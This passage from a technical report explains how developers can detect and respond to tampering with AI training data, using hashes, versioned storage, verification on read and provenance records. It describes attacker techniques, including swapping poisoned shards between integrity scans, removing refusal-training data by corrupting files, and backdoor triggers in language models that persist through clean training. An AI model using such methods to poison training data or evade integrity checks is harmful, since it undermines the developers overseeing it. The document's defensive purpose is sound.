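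Their own method reads only a small part of the file. The customer encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it, which the company can't distinguish from the rest. The customer later asks for some of these blocks. If the company has damaged 20% of the file, each check block has a one in five chance of being damaged, so asking for a few hundred makes discovery almost certain.

Three altered bits would probably go undetected, because the check blocks typically make up only about 2% of the file. The customer therefore also adds an error-correcting code, extra data that can be used to repair small amounts of damage, so the check blocks only need to detect larger changes. The whole scheme makes the file about 15% larger.

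In the other group's paper, *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007), the customer computes a tag for each block of the file. The company can combine the tags of many blocks into one short proof, which the customer can check without seeing the blocks. In the paper's example, 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are damaged, and checking 460 random blocks finds the damage with more than 99% probability. Ateniese and colleagues also point out that sampling can't reliably detect a change as small as one byte, and they too recommend adding an error-correcting code.

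The number of blocks to check stays at about 460 however large the file is, as long as the damaged share stays at 1%. This helps less against data poisoning, because experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker may need about 250 poisoned documents whether the dataset is large or small. If the running example had ten times as many documents, the poisoned share would be a tenth as large, and the developer would have to check about 28 million documents instead of 2.8 million.

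These methods are best suited to backups, which a developer may leave with another company for years without reading. They are awkward for shards in daily use because a training program can't read a file in Juels and Kaliski's format until another program has decoded it. An intruder who controls the developer's encoding program can encode poisoned data correctly.

### Checks triggered by a write

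Most cloud storage services can send a message whenever someone creates, replaces or deletes a file. A monitoring program can respond by hashing the file and comparing it with the baseline, usually within minutes. If an attacker alters shard 480 an hour before training reads it, this check has a good chance of finding the change in time, compared with 4% for a daily scan. Nobody should write to a finished shard, so the message is a warning even before the program computes the hash.

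While the packing program creates new shards, it will trigger 1,000 messages of its own. The monitoring program can accept a new file if the file's hash appears in a signed manifest and raise an alarm otherwise. It should not accept a file just because the packing program's account wrote it, since an attacker may have stolen that account.

*Development-time threats*, by the security nonprofit OWASP, suggests looking for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases by the security company Sophos, found that 88% of ransomware attacks began encrypting files outside the victim's business hours. But programs in a training pipeline write data all night, so the time of a change is a useful signal mainly for accounts that belong to people.

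Checks of this kind work only if the storage service sends a message, and it sends none when a disk fails or when someone who controls the server edits the disk directly. An intruder with administrator rights can also turn the messages off before altering anything. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on a year of investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes intruders who disguise changes to files and clear system logs. Mandiant advises organisations to copy logs to a central location immediately and to raise an alarm if the logs stop arriving.

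The developer can test write messages in a similar way. A small program could write a harmless test file every ten minutes, and the monitoring system would raise an alarm if no message followed. The storage service's messages don't cover the caches beside the processors, so those need their own monitoring. A regular full scan is still necessary to catch alterations that produced no message.

### Checksums kept by the storage service

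Storage services keep their own checksums, but these don't necessarily replace a separate baseline. AWS's *Checking object integrity in Amazon S3* explains that Amazon's upload programs compute a checksum and send it with the file. The S3 storage service then recomputes the checksum and, if the two match, stores the file and checksum together. A match confirms that the file arrived undamaged.

A matching checksum in Amazon S3 doesn't confirm that anyone approved the file's contents. If an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password to replace a shard of training data with a poisoned one, S3 computes a new checksum from the poisoned shard and stores it with the file. Anyone who later compares the file with its stored checksum will find that they match.

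Comparing two copies has the same weakness. DuraCloud's *Checksum Verification* describes a digital archive that compares checksums across independent copies of each file to find data that has decayed in storage. This works well for decay, which is unlikely to affect both copies in the same way. But if the system automatically copies each new version to the second location, the poisoned shard will soon be in both places and the checksums will match again.

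Stored checksums become useful when the developer compares them with a baseline kept elsewhere. The monitoring program can fetch each file's stored checksum from S3 and check 1,000 SHA-256 values against the manifest without downloading a terabyte of data. If the attacker's upload didn't include a SHA-256 value, S3 will return none, which is also a warning.

According to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026), S3 adds a CRC64NVME checksum if the uploader supplies none. An attacker can forge this 64-bit CRC, so the developer has to choose a different algorithm. Of the ten that S3 now supports, only SHA-256 and SHA-512 are suitable for detecting deliberate changes. The others are three CRCs, three fast non-cryptographic hashes from the XXHash family, and MD5 and SHA-1, which are both broken.

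Programs often upload large files in parts, and S3 may then store a composite checksum, computed from the checksums of the parts. This differs from the hash of the whole file and changes if someone uploads the same file in parts of a different size. The developer should also record the composite checksum in the baseline, or ask S3 to compute a hash of the whole file.

S3 has offered such a service since August 2025, when AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content of stored* (2025) announced it. The developer supplies a list of files, and S3 reads and hashes them in place, so nobody has to download them. AWS's *Efficiently verify Amazon S3 data at scale with compute checksum operation* shows that the job needs permission to read the data but not to write to it. Its example uses CRC64NVME for speed, so a developer who copies it should change the algorithm to SHA-256. AWS charges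 for each job and for the amount of data processed.

The service can take a few hours to produce its report, or up to a week for files in the cheapest archive storage, according to AWS's *Compute checksums*. This is too slow for hourly monitoring. The report contains only the computed values, which the developer's own program has to compare with the baseline. An attacker who can write to the location where S3 delivers the report could replace it with a false one, so that location also needs protection.

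The list of files can cause errors too. If the list names specific versions, S3 hashes those, so the report may show that the original shard 480 is intact while training reads a newer, poisoned one. If it doesn't name versions, S3 hashes the latest ones. The developer should check whichever versions the training program will request. A fixed list also leaves out any shard an attacker has added, but S3 can build a new list for each job from everything in a folder.

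All of these checks depend on the provider answering honestly. A dishonest provider could save the original hash and return it every time without reading the file. Juels and Kaliski's secret keys solve this problem. Few developers need to worry about this with a large cloud company, and those who do can download a random sample and hash it themselves.

### Versioned and write-once storage

Many storage services can keep every version of a file. If an attacker replaces shard 480, the service stores the poisoned file as a new version and keeps the original. A finished shard should have only one version, so a second one is easy to notice in a listing. The developer can then restore the original and compare the two versions to see what changed.

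If a training program requests the version recorded in the signed manifest instead of the latest one, it will read the original data even if nobody has noticed the attack. The same is true of datasets on Hugging Face.

AWS notes in its billing guide that customers pay for every version they keep. In the running example, replacing one shard adds only 0.1% to the storage bill. But if the developer repacked the whole dataset every week and kept all the versions, the storage it pays for would grow by a terabyte each week.

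An intruder with enough permissions can delete the old versions. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that ransomware groups now systematically destroy backups, including those in cloud storage, so that victims can't recover without paying. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the company's main login system and storing them where nobody can alter them.

Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. In the strictest mode, even an administrator can't remove the lock early. But on S3 the lock protects only a particular version of a file, so someone can still upload a new version under the same name. A training program that requests the latest version would then read the poisoned version, even though the original is still locked. Locking the data and requesting a specific version work well together, but neither is enough alone.

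Locking stored data against changes can be a problem if the developer later has to delete something, such as a person's private information. The NSA and its partners recommend append-only storage where feasible, but acknowledge that organisations may need to delete old material.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

There are no published figures on how long altered training data goes undiscovered. The closest available figures are for dwell time, the time from a break-in until the victim discovers it, and they vary greatly.

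In the cases Sophos reviewed from November 2024 to October 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of three days. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's latest finding that the 602 organisations it studied took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

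The table applies these figures to the intruder in the running example, who got in on 1 March and altered shard 480 on 10 March.

| Figure | Days | Date of discovery | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, median | 3 | 4 March | Shard 480 still intact |
| Mandiant, median | 14 | 15 March | Shard altered, training has not read it |
| Mandiant, espionage median | 122 | 1 July | Training has read the shard, model not yet released |
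| IBM, average | 183 | 31 August | Model in use |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM average | 393 | 29 March the next year | Model in use for over eight months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different kinds of victims. Of the organisations in the Sophos data, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and many were already paying Sophos to monitor their systems. IBM reports an average, which a few very long cases can raise far above the median. Ransomware also shortens the typical dwell time because the attackers usually want the victim to know about the attack. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers notified the victim 44% of the time.

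Someone who alters training data has no reason to announce it, so the espionage figure is probably the best guide. Attacks through suppliers are also a likely route to training data. The security company Cycode reports that organisations in IBM's study took an average of 258 days to identify and contain such attacks, compared with 247 days for all breaches.

Even the espionage figure may be too optimistic, because it covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. It also measures the time until the victim noticed any sign of the intruder, and the intruder may have altered files that nobody checked. A company could find the intruder on day 14, close the account, and still train on the poisoned shard. A daily hash scan would detect the change to the shard within a day, however well the intruder had hidden, as long as the intruder couldn't interfere with the scan or the baseline.

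Dwell times also affect how long the developer should keep access logs and old versions of the data. Mandiant warns that the usual 90-day retention period is too short for intrusions that last more than a year. If the developer in the running example kept logs for 90 days and learned of the problem from users on 30 September, the logs would go back only to early July. The hashes would still show that someone had altered shard 480, but the record of who wrote to it on 10 March would be gone.

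## Verifying data at the moment of training

A scheduled scan reads the stored files at one time and the training program reads them at another. An attacker who knows both times can alter a shard after one scan and restore it before the next. Suppose the attacker in the running example does this on 20 April, the day training reads shard 480:

| Time | Event | Does the stored shard match the baseline? |
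|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 02:00 | Daily scan | Yes |
| 20 April, 03:00 | Attacker swaps in a poisoned copy | No |
| 20 April, 04:00 | Training program reads the shard | No |
| 20 April, 04:10 | Attacker restores the original | Yes |
| 21 April, 02:00 | Daily scan | Yes |

An attacker can swap in a poisoned shard after one integrity scan and restore the original before the next. Both scans match, but the model has been trained on the poisoned documents. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. If the storage bucket keeps old versions or sends a message after every write, the two swaps will leave traces. A cache on the training machines usually does neither, so a careful attacker would swap the shard there.

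Verification on read closes this gap. When the training program loads shard 480 at 04:00, it hashes the shard and compares the result with the signed manifest. The hashes differ, so the program stops before the model trains on the shard. Hashing a one-gigabyte shard takes about a second, so at 25 shards a day the check adds less than half a minute.

### Using the same bytes that the program checked

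The check protects the model only if the program trains on the bytes it hashed. A common mistake is to hash the file on disk and then reopen it to read the text, which lets an attacker swap the file in between. The program should read the shard into memory, hash that copy and train on it. If it loads the shard again for a second pass through the dataset, it has to repeat the check.

The same risk applies to the lists of web links that Carlini and colleagues studied. A program that downloads a picture to check its hash and then downloads it again for training may receive two different pictures.

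Memory mapping can cause a file to be read from disk a second time without the programmer noticing. It lets a program treat a file on disk as if it were already in memory, while the operating system fetches each piece when the program needs it. Even if the program hashes the whole file at the start, the operating system may later discard some pieces and fetch them from disk again. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) note in *PAL\*M* that widely used training libraries map datasets this way by default, and that an attacker can alter the file during training.

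One method hashes each record when the training program draws it. Because training usually draws records in random order, the method uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. In a toy version, three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the program multiplies them to get 105 regardless of which it draws first. The real method multiplies much larger numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an attacker can't supply record 20 when the program requests record 10.

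The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on a dataset of books. With the data on disk, their method made training 5.9% slower. Fine-tuning three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters took about 1% to 2% longer. The method takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of the model, so the percentage slowdown is smaller for models that take longer to process each record. When the whole GPT-2 dataset fitted in protected memory, it needed to be hashed only once, and training was 0.014% slower.

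At 2.4 milliseconds per document, the multiset hash would take about 103 hours of processor time for the 155 million documents in the running example. Ordinary SHA-256 hashes would take about 17 minutes. The multiset hash also produces a single value for all the records, so the program can check it only after reading them. It suits an outsider who wants a compact record of the data used in training. A developer who wants to keep poisoned text out of the model should instead compare each document's ordinary hash with the manifest. The 5 gigabytes of hashes fit easily in a training machine's memory.

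### The procedure and the abort rule

A training run with verification on read has five steps:

1. Name the exact dataset version and its root in the run's settings, never "latest".
2. Check the signature on the root, and check that the manifest produces that root.
3. Hash each shard or record in memory and compare it with the manifest.
4. Stop before any mismatching data reaches the model.
5. Save the root with the finished model.

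The NSA and its partners recommend a version of this rule, in which an organisation checks a database's certificate when a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. The program in *Poisoned Acoustics* likewise checks the root before it loads any data and aborts if the root is wrong.

The third step is necessary even if the whole dataset matched on the first morning, because a long run gives an attacker plenty of time to alter shards that haven't been read yet. At 25 shards a day, 39 days pass between reading shard 1 and reading shard 1,000.

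Developers may be reluctant to stop an expensive run because of one bad shard. They can reduce the delay by loading and checking each shard while the model trains on the previous one. In the running example, training on each shard takes almost an hour, so if a check finds a mismatch, there is time to fetch a clean copy before the processors run out of data. The program has to keep the checked copy in memory until training uses it, because otherwise someone could alter the data after the check.

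A damaged network transfer also causes a mismatch, so the program can reasonably fetch the shard again. If the second copy matches, it is safe to use, but the program should still raise an alarm, because an attacker may have restored the original between the two attempts. The program shouldn't skip the shard, because an attacker could then remove chosen data from training, such as the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, by damaging the files that contain it.

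Saving the root with the model lets the developer find every model trained on a dataset version that later turns out to be poisoned. The record should also include the training code, the settings and the random seeds (the starting numbers a program uses to generate its random choices). *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes linking the data, preparation scripts, settings and trained weights in one structure of hashes. A change to any of them produces a different root.

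None of this helps if the attacker can edit the training program and remove the check. In the inventory, anyone who can log in to the training machines can alter the caches, and some of those people can probably alter the program too. The developer should therefore start the program from a signed copy that those people can't change.

### Recording legitimate changes

The training program checks the finished shards, but the developer's first baseline covers the raw files. In between, the developer cleans and deduplicates the text, then tokenises it by splitting it into tokens and replacing each with a number. These steps change the bytes, so hashes of the raw files can't confirm that the shards are right. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies hashes' dependence on exact bytes as a key drawback of cryptographic methods for disclosing training data.

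Each stage should therefore sign a record containing the hashes of its input, its code and its output. The code's hash should also cover the settings, since changing a filter's threshold can remove as much data as rewriting the filter. The table shows a chain of three stages, with each hash shortened to two characters.

| Stage | Input | Code and settings | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 4a | c1 | 7e |
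| Deduplication | 7e | d5 | 92 |
| Tokenising and packing | 92 | f8 | b3 |

The chain is intact if 4a is the root that the developer signed when the raw data arrived, each output matches the next stage's input, and somebody approved the three code hashes. The training program then checks its data against b3. The next table shows where an alteration would break the chain.

| What the attacker alters | Where the break appears |
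|---|---|
| A raw file before cleaning | The input to cleaning is no longer 4a |
| A cleaned file before deduplication | Cleaning produced 7e, but deduplication received something else |
| The deduplication program | The code hash is no longer d5 |
| A finished shard | The training program's check fails |

Comparing only each stage's output hash with the next stage's input hash will miss the altered deduplication program. If the program produces an output with the hash 95, the tokenising stage will correctly record 95 as its input. The two values match, so only the code hash reveals the change.

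An attacker who controls the machine that runs deduplication can also write d5 in the record while running different code. To detect this, the developer can repeat the stage on another machine and compare the outputs. The stage must then produce identical bytes every time, so its programmers have to fix the order of the files and any random seeds.

*Atlas* (2025) proposes a system for keeping such records. It signs a description of each file and each processing step, sends the descriptions to a public log, and runs the processing code in secure hardware that the machine's owner can't tamper with. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that *Atlas* hashes whole files, so an attacker could still alter a file between the check and a random read. Their own system can also cover preprocessing, but it slows preprocessing proportionally more than training because preparing a record takes so little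 work. Preprocessing took about 60% longer when the system hashed every record with the data on disk, but only 0.4% longer with the data in memory.

Some changes to the data happen after the check. For example, an image program may randomly flip or crop pictures as it loads them, to add variety to the training data. The developer can record the hash of the loading code and the random seed, which are enough to reproduce these temporary changes later.

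### Data with no earlier version

Some data has no trusted earlier copy. The agencies point out that a web crawl, for example, has no original curated version whose hash a downloader could check. The developer can only hash each page as it arrives.

The same is true of streams, such as sensor readings or customer conversations that arrive all day. The developer can divide a stream into batches and link them in a hash chain, where each hash covers the new batch and the previous hash:

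*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ batch *t*)

If someone alters batch 3, its hash and every later hash will change. The developer should regularly copy the newest hash to a protected account, or an attacker could alter batch 3 and recompute all of those hashes.

*Attestream* (2026) applies this idea to data that a supplier delivers in instalments. The supplier registers each dataset's hash before delivering it, and both parties sign a delivery record that points to the previous delivery. When the customer trains a model, it registers the model's hash with a link to the delivery used for training. Anyone with access to the records can then trace the model back to that delivery.

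Reinforcement learning leaves even less time for checks. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model learns from the scores. The attempts, called rollouts, don't exist until training has started, and the model may learn from them minutes after producing them.

The machine that produces a rollout can sign it immediately, and the training program can check the signature when it reads the rollout. The signature should cover the task, the attempt, the score and the version of the model that made the attempt. If it left out the score, an attacker could change a 0 to a 1 and reward the model for a bad answer.

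A signature doesn't show that the signing machine produced the rollout honestly, which matters most when the machines belong to strangers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system for reinforcement learning on computers spread around the world. The system's relay servers keep only the last five versions of the model, and it typically rejects rollouts from outdated versions.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) adds a way to check which version of the model a machine used. For each token, the system makes a four-byte summary of 32 of its internal values. A validator can check these summaries against the correct version, allowing for small differences between processors. The researchers ran their system with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming tasks. The check can reveal a modified model, but it doesn't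 show that the task or the score was right.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, recorded reinforcement learning in a hash-linked ledger, then replayed the recorded actions to check whether they produced the same results. Liu tried this only on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, and didn't test replay on different hardware. Liu also notes that replay verifies the record but can't establish that the recorder was honest.

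### Ledgers and proofs that tie a model to its data

A developer that trusts its own training machines can stop after the five-step procedure. But a customer or regulator may want evidence that the developer trained the model on the data it named. A saved root doesn't provide that evidence, because anyone can attach the root of a clean dataset to a model trained on a different one.

Berghoff proposed a hash tree that covers the whole training run. It contains the hash of every training item, their order in training, the model's design, the training settings, the random seeds and the starting weights. The developer signs the root. A verifier then checks the hashes, repeats the training, and sees whether it produces the same model.

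Repeating a whole run is usually too expensive, so Berghoff also describes a partial check. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intermediate points, and includes them in the tree. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints at random and repeats only those. If there are *m* intervals, the verifier repeats *v*, and the developer has lied about *a* of them, the chance of missing every lie is about

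*p* = *e*^(−*av*/*m*).

In Berghoff's example, five of 2,500 training intervals are false and the verifier repeats 50 of the 2,500, so the lies go unnoticed about 90% of the time. To reduce that chance to 1%, the verifier would have to repeat about 60% of the training. A dishonest developer can also put all the poison into one interval and understate how many training steps it contained. Repeating 50 intervals would then give only a 2% chance of catching the lie.

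Berghoff estimates the storage the scheme needs but not the time per batch. If each batch in the running example contained 1,000 documents, hashing one would take about 7 milliseconds, and listing its document numbers would take about 4 kilobytes. Repeating a batch, however, takes as much computation as the original training step. Checkpoints need the most storage. Berghoff allows up to 2 gigabytes per checkpoint for a model with 134 million parameters, including the extra values that some training methods keep. At that rate, 2,500 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model would take up almost 500 terabytes.

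*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler ledger that records each training step without requiring anyone to repeat it. Its linked entries list the documents in each batch and a hash of the updated weights. The chain shows whether someone edited the record later, but not whether the training happened as described. The dataset root is computed from document identifiers, so unless each identifier is a hash of the document's text, an attacker could rewrite a document without changing the root.

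*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a method for a developer to convince an outsider of which data produced a model. The verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well for a short time after training on it, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the documents that supposedly came just before it, the developer probably didn't use them. The verifier can also repeat the training for a few suspicious intervals, but has to accept small differences because hardware noise prevents two runs from producing identical weights.

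This method is good at detecting large false claims about the training data, but the researchers acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the claimed one in only a few items. The 250 poisoned documents among 155 million are an example of such a small difference.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to what detecting data poisoning requires. It records a hash of every batch and short summaries of the weights before and after each step, and signs the records in a chain. It also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded batch produces the recorded change in the weights. An outsider can then ask whether a particular text was in the training data. The practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour.

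Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that a calculation followed stated rules. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses them to tie a fine-tuned model to a manifest of its data sources and preprocessing. The method covers only a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added weights. Generating the proofs for 10,000 training steps would still take between 47 and 87 hours.

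Proving ordinary training is far slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a modest image-recognition network. At that speed, the 155,000 batches in the running example would take more than four years. Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model scores on passages that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. This is much faster, but it doesn't show which data the model learned from, and a backdoor would go undetected unless the auditor's passages happened to contain the trigger.

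The remaining approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The hardware also signs a statement listing the software it loaded, so an outsider can confirm that the training program still included its hash check. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran their system in such an environment, with one protected graphics processor.

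*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside an ordinary processor's protected area is often impractical, because training depends on fast graphics processors. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips extend protection to the graphics processors, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) notes that they also encrypt the links between multiple graphics processors.

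The table compares the largest tests of the methods that tie a model to its data.

| Method | Largest test | Reported extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger (Xu and colleagues) | 12 training examples per subject | None given |
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | As little as 1.3% of the training computation |
| Signed chain with replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
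| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Secure hardware (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Full training at 124 million parameters, fine-tuning at 8 billion | 5.9% more time for full training, 1.4% for fine-tuning |

None of these tests covers full training of a model as large as the 13-billion-parameter one in the running example, and leading developers train much larger models on thousands of processors. Liu and Sharma did test training spread over several machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues left distributed training for future work, because a verifier would have to combine evidence from every machine and allow for the possibility that an attacker controls some of them.

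## Responding when a hash does not match

When a daily scan finds that a shard no longer matches its baseline hash, an attacker may have altered it, but an engineer may also have repacked it without telling anyone, or a disk may have failed. The developer has to find out which happened without destroying the evidence, and then decide what to do about any model already trained on the altered data.

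### The first steps

The scanning program should first hash the shard again from a second machine, because faulty memory in the first one can produce a wrong hash. If the second hash doesn't match the baseline either, the developer should:

1. Stop every program that reads or copies the shard.
2. Preserve the altered copy and the access logs.
3. Compare the altered copy with an authentic one.
4. Identify who or what wrote it.
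5. List every model that has read the shard since the last check that matched.

Stopping the copying programs is as urgent as stopping the training run, because a scheduled backup could replace the last clean backup with the altered shard. The developer should also suspend any rule that automatically deletes old file versions or logs.

Before restoring the shard, the developer should copy the altered file to write-once storage, together with its version number, its upload time and the logs. Overwriting the altered file would destroy the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. If the attacker planted a backdoor, the poisoned documents probably contain the trigger, which testers otherwise have almost no chance of guessing.

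The authentic copy can be an older version or a backup, as long as its hash matches the signed manifest. If each document has its own hash, the comparison takes minutes and gives a complete list of the altered documents. Any change made by an intruder calls for an incident response, because even two flipped labels show that the intruder can write to the data. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli consider a company that has already trained a model on a partner's altered dataset. They suggest minor retraining for two flipped labels and an incident response for thousands, which is too lenient about small changes. The number of altered records is more useful for estimating the damage to the model.

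The storage log records which account uploaded the new version, but an attacker may have stolen that account's password. The developer should ask the account's owner about the upload, check where the login came from, and list everything else the account has written. They should also immediately hash all the other files, including labels, split files, backups and programs, because an intruder who altered one shard may have altered more.

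To list the models that may be affected, the developer searches the logs for every program that read shard 480 after the last matching check. This search covers 24 hours if scans run daily, but otherwise goes back to the day the packing program wrote the shard. The root saved with each model is not enough, because a run that didn't verify its data could have read poisoned documents and still saved the root of the clean dataset version it was supposed to use. The list should also include fine-tuned versions of the affected models, models trained on their output, and datasets made from the altered shard.

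### Telling the causes apart

The logs and the comparison together usually point to one cause:

| Cause | Upload in the log? | Difference from the authentic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Approved update | Yes | The change that somebody approved |
| Re-encoding | Yes | Different bytes, identical documents |
| Storage fault | No | Flipped bits, zeros or misplaced blocks |
| Tampering through an account | Yes, if logging was on | Altered documents or labels |
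| Tampering directly on the disk | No | Altered documents or labels |

The storage service's own checksum is a poor baseline, but it can help distinguish a poisoned upload from a disk fault. After a poisoned upload, the file matches the service's checksum but not the developer's manifest. A file damaged by a disk fault usually matches neither.

To recognise re-encoding, the developer decodes both copies and compares the contents exactly, including spaces and punctuation.

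Storage faults leave characteristic marks. Kelemen (2007), in *Silent Corruptions*, sorted the faults found at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, into four types:

- one or two flipped bits in a byte, usually caused by bad memory
- small chunks of random-looking data, mostly 128 to 512 bytes long
- blocks of 64 kilobytes containing old data or data from elsewhere on the disk
- runs of zeros

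Old data is the easiest of these to mistake for tampering, because it can be readable text. In the running example, a 64-kilobyte block would hold about ten documents. But a misplaced block would normally begin and end in the middle of a document, whereas an attacker would be more likely to replace whole documents.

A flipped bit can also be ambiguous, because either a memory fault or tampering could have caused it. Computers store the characters "0" and "1" as bytes that differ by one bit, so if a label file uses 0 for cars and 1 for trucks, relabelling one truck as a car looks exactly like a memory fault. But a memory fault is not a believable explanation if 48 labels have changed, all from truck to car.

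Pictures downloaded from the web are the hardest case, because websites often change them for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M pictures from 2018 with copies downloaded in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized, cropped or re-encoded them. A developer who rejected every mismatch would keep only about a third of the dataset.

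An apparent change of ownership can be misleading too. When Carlini and colleagues looked for CC3M domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed, comparing cryptographic hashes turned up two domains that comparing the pictures by appearance had not. In both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the website had re-encoded its pictures.

An attacker can fool a perceptual hash, so the developer should treat each changed picture as new data and inspect it before accepting it. The developer should then keep a copy and hash that, so that later changes on the website no longer cause alarms.

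### How many false alarms to expect

*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, is the largest field study of silent storage faults. It followed 1.53 million disks for up to 41 months from January 2004. Each year, 0.466% of nearline disks, the cheaper kind, developed at least one checksum mismatch, compared with 0.042% of the more expensive enterprise disks. Half of the affected disks had three damaged blocks or fewer, but 1% of the affected disks accounted for more than half of all mismatches.

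If the terabyte in the running example filled ten nearline disks, the developer could expect a fault about once every 21 years. The true rate is probably even lower, because the storage systems in the study kept a checksum for each 4-kilobyte block and could usually rebuild a damaged block from other disks before anyone read it.

Faults were much more frequent at CERN. Kelemen's program wrote known patterns to about 3,500 machines and read them back. It found about 1,000 incidents in 41 petabytes of traffic, or one per 41 terabytes. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a six-month CERN study that found 500 errors in about 97 petabytes of written data, or one per 194 terabytes.

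A daily scan of one terabyte reads 365 terabytes a year, which would give about nine false alarms a year at the higher rate and two at the lower. Both estimates are probably high for finished shards, because the CERN tests wrote new data constantly and some faults occur during writing. However, the estimates include faults in memory, controllers and software, some of which a study of disks alone would miss.

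Most false alarms would come from people doing their jobs. The next table uses the higher CERN rate and assumes that:

- annotators save one batch of label edits on each of 250 working days
- the developer repacks five shards a month to delete documents
- the developer changes the compression method once a year, which rewrites all 1,000 shards

| Cause | Mismatches a year | Mismatches without a valid change record |
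|---|---|---|
| Label edits | 250 | 5 |
| Repacked shards | 60 | 1 |
| New compression | 1,000 | 0 |
| Storage faults | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 1,319 | 15 |

The last column shows the effect of signed change records. Before replacing a file, the person responsible signs a record of its old hash, its new hash and the reason for the change. When the scan finds a mismatch, the monitoring program looks for a valid record with exactly those two hashes and raises an alarm only if there isn't one. If staff forget the record for 2% of label edits and repacked shards, as we assume in the table, the developer would get an alarm about every 24 days, which is rare enough to investigate each one properly.

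The record has to include the new hash. If it contained only the plan to repack shard 480 on 10 March, an attacker could alter the shard that day without raising an alarm.

### Restoring the data or repairing the model

If no model has been trained on the altered shard, the developer restores it from the authentic copy, checks its hash and continues as planned. If a model has been trained on it, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain from the beginning, or try to remove the altered data's effect from the finished model.

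Returning to a checkpoint saved before training read shard 480 is as reliable as retraining and usually takes less computation. At the rate Berghoff allows for, a checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model is about 194 gigabytes, so keeping one for each of the 40 days of training would take about 8 terabytes. Checkpoints need the same protection as the data, because an attacker could alter them too.

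Both options work only if the developer first removes enough of the poison from the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. Retraining without 80% of those examples didn't remove the harm, because the model learned it again from the remaining 20%. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out the same problem with backdoor triggers. A developer who has a hash for each document can avoid this problem, at least for changes made after the baseline, because the comparison finds every altered document.

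Without a baseline, the developer has to work backwards from a bad output. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* presents a method that estimates how strongly each training example influenced that output. The method then modifies the input that caused it, for instance by transforming a picture, and selects the examples whose estimated influence drops sharply. Retraining without those examples removed the poison's effect in tests of three attacks on vision models. The tests didn't cover language models.

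### Whether more clean training removes a backdoor

A developer who discovers poisoned data partway through a run may hope that training on the remaining clean data will remove its effect. Souly and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that switches a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. They poisoned the model in three ways until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at speeds that differed between the poisoning methods. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers couldn't say what determined how long a backdoor lasted.

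Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. In a related experiment, the poisoned model sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. During clean training, it soon stopped responding to these strings, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. The backdoor therefore became harder to discover by accident.

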